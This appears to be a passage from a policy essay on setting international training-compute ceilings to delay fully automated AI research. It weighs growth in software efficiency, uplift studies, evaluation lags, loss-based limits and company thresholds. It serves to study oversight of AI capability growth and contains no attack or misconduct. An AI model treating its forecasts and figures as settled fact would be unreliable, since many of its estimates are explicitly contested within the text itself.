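| | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Time until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, no ceiling | 3.3 times | 3 times | 12 months |
| Double pace, no ceiling | 3.3 times | 30 times | 6 months |
| Old pace, ceiling at today's level | None | 3 times | 25 months |
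| Double pace, ceiling at today's level | None | 30 times | 8 months |

The ceiling gives the parties 13 months at the old pace, but only two months at double the pace. The time falls so far because all the extra speed in the example comes from software, which fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. To keep the margin from shrinking, the parties would have to lower the ceiling by a factor of three every year at the old pace, and by a factor of thirty at the new one.

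The example may understate how much freezing training compute would slow progress, because some improvements save more compute in larger runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Companies that could no longer scale up would miss such gains, so software efficiency might grow more slowly under a ceiling than it does now.

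A ceiling on the size of a single run leaves a company free to use the rest of its R&D compute, perhaps nine-tenths of the total, to find better methods. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to growth in R&D compute and concludes that this favors regulations that restrict R&D compute as a whole.

### Why uplift doesn't convert into FLOP

Uplift doesn't rise predictably with training compute, because it also depends on tools, on the compute available for running models and on how a company organizes its work. A negotiator therefore can't use training compute alone to tell when uplift becomes dangerous. Ines's employer could raise her uplift without training anything, by giving her better tools and enough chips to run ten agents at once. OpenAI made a similar change when it increased the share of research compute spent on coding inference 100-fold, and no limit on training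 would have prevented it. Uplift could keep rising under a ceiling on training compute, and two companies with equally large models could report very different uplift figures.

More training compute doesn't always produce a more useful model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. The total including experiments was probably higher for GPT-5, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A ceiling on final runs could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5, the more useful model.

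Reinforcement learning is a larger example. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of the faster progress it brought would make time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be, with compute costs growing no faster than before. The essay infers that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed.

### How old the evidence is when it appears

Uplift studies also come out after companies have moved on to newer models. METR began its second developer trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on May 8. METR also judged that Anthropic's July 15 models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but that review did not come out until November 5, 113 days after July 15.

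In 113 days, effective compute doubles if it grows tenfold a year and quadruples if it grows a hundredfold a year. The largest training runs usually take three or four months by outside estimates (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*), so a company that started a run on July 15 could have finished it by the time METR's review came out.

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss took even longer to become public. Cotra, Denain and their co-author date the change in trend to February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until late November, nine months later.

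Evaluators with access inside a company can detect a faster pace much sooner. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its work there ended, and its data included unreleased models. The faster pace was much harder to see without them. But even evaluators with this access need models from several months to tell a change of pace from one lucky release. An agreement that relies on uplift as a warning should therefore assume the warning will come at least a few months late.

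### Other warning signs

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D. Some would tell a negotiator more than uplift does:

| Metric | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | How quickly a ceiling has to come down | Mixes better methods with better data and larger scale |
| AI alone compared with people working with AI | Whether people still add anything | Needs many experts, and results depend on the tasks |
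| Share of R&D spending that goes to compute | Whether chips are replacing salaries | Also rises when companies simply train larger models |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Whether AI may start a training run by itself | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Number of AI researchers employed | Whether the company still needs them | May stay high until the last human task is automated |

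The first metric is the most useful for setting a ceiling, because it measures the growth in software efficiency that reduces the margin. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as moderate to high. The second metric comes closest to testing for full automation. If adding an expert to a group of agents no longer improves results on a wide range of research tasks, people are no longer needed for that work, regardless of the company's uplift.

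Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 14 metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. Like uplift, the metrics can also change little just before a large change in the pace of research. Automating the last job left to people, such as choosing research directions, would barely move most of them but could speed up progress dramatically. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and would have a reason to understate automation if they fear government intervention, so an agreement would need outsiders to check the figures.

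AI companies also have their own warning thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold is defined by uplift, so it has all the problems of uplift. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached a separate goal, building an "automated research intern". FutureSearch, a forecasting service, put the chance that the system meets a strict definition of that goal at 43%, mainly because of doubts about how autonomous it is. An intern is also junior to a mid-career engineer, so the announcement doesn't establish that OpenAI's models have reached the High level.

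Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that accelerates machine learning R&D and another for AI that automates it. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, and FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that the company will report crossing either one before the end of 2027. Anthropic says it may be about to meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Google DeepMind may be further behind, or its thresholds may be harder to meet, but the published definitions differ too much to show which.

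None of these thresholds includes a FLOP figure. The parties to an agreement could use them to decide when to lower a ceiling, but not where to set it initially.

Pretraining loss is a more direct alternative to FLOP. When Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, he also proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods, which a limit on FLOP ignores. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered loss a much better basis than compute alone.

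Anthropic's chief science officer was more cautious in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also be easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. A limit on FLOP covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning if the agreement counts both. The two limits fail in different ways, so an agreement could reasonably use them together.

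### Above, at or below the frontier

The table shows how long a fixed ceiling would prevent full automation if software efficiency grew threefold a year. Each row is a guess at how much training compute full automation would take with today's methods.

| Compute needed, relative to today's largest run | Ceiling at 3 times today's largest run | Ceiling at today's largest run | Ceiling at a tenth of it |
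|---|---|---|---|
| Half | No protection | No protection | 18 months |
| 2 times | No protection | 8 months | 33 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 100 times | 38 months | 50 months | 75 months |

If software efficiency grew thirtyfold a year, each period would be about a third as long.

*Room above the frontier.* The best evidence that AI is still far from automating AI research is what it can't yet do, such as contributing much on its own to the most important parts of model training or doing well at research without a clear score. The recent acceleration may also have causes that won't last. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got a one-time gain from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. gw similarly thinks OpenAI's loss fell because the company, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, applied two years of ordinary human research and its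 unused compute in quick succession.

If they are right, the feedback from AI to AI research is weaker than METR thinks, and full automation is probably further away. But a new training method weakens a compute ceiling just as much whether people or AI discover it, and in nostalgebraist's account, progress doubled without unusual growth in training compute. That account is therefore a better argument against imminent runaway progress than for a generous ceiling. Todd's early suggestion that Mythos reflected an unusually large training run would, if correct, better support the case for compute limits, because it would mean that capability still depends heavily on scale.

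A ceiling could sit at the frontier, the largest amount of compute already used to train a model. No evaluator has found a model at that level that can fully automate AI research. There are no models above it to test, so any estimate of the remaining margin has to be extrapolated. This is a good reason not to set the ceiling higher, but a weaker reason to think today's level will stay safe, since the tests cover only today's methods. Even at the old pace of software progress, 3× a year, a fixed ceiling at this level would last five years only if full automation with today's methods took at least 243 (3⁵) times the compute of today's largest run.

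The evidence doesn't show that a compute ceiling must sit below the frontier. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but dramatic acceleration can come well before full automation. Even if Cotra is right, today's largest runs may be too small to produce a model that does all the work. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, but a short forecast doesn't prove that the distance in compute is small. If full automation is a year away, it needs ten times today's effective compute if growth continues at the old pace, and a hundred times at double that pace.

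The stronger argument for a lower ceiling is that full automation may become possible with today's training compute within a year or two, and an international agreement would have to last longer than that. Unless the parties can lower the ceiling quickly and repeatedly, they have to set it low enough at the start to allow for several years of software progress.

If a compute ceiling is set below the frontier, some existing models will already exceed it. Companies could keep using those models for research, improve the tools around them, or train smaller models on their output, so the agreement would also need rules for how companies use them. A lower ceiling would also cover more developers, since Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2027.

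A ceiling set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. If it is too low, the world goes without better models for medicine, science and ordinary work, and companies or countries that resent the loss may cheat or leave the agreement. The parties can correct this by raising the ceiling, because the chips will still be there. If the ceiling is too high, a company may automate AI research while complying with the agreement, and on the record so far outsiders might find out about four months later. Lowering the ceiling then would not take the model away from the company. The risk that the agreement collapses is a serious reason not to set the ceiling far lower than necessary, but the difference in what can be undone favors starting at or below the frontier and raising the ceiling if tests show a wide margin.
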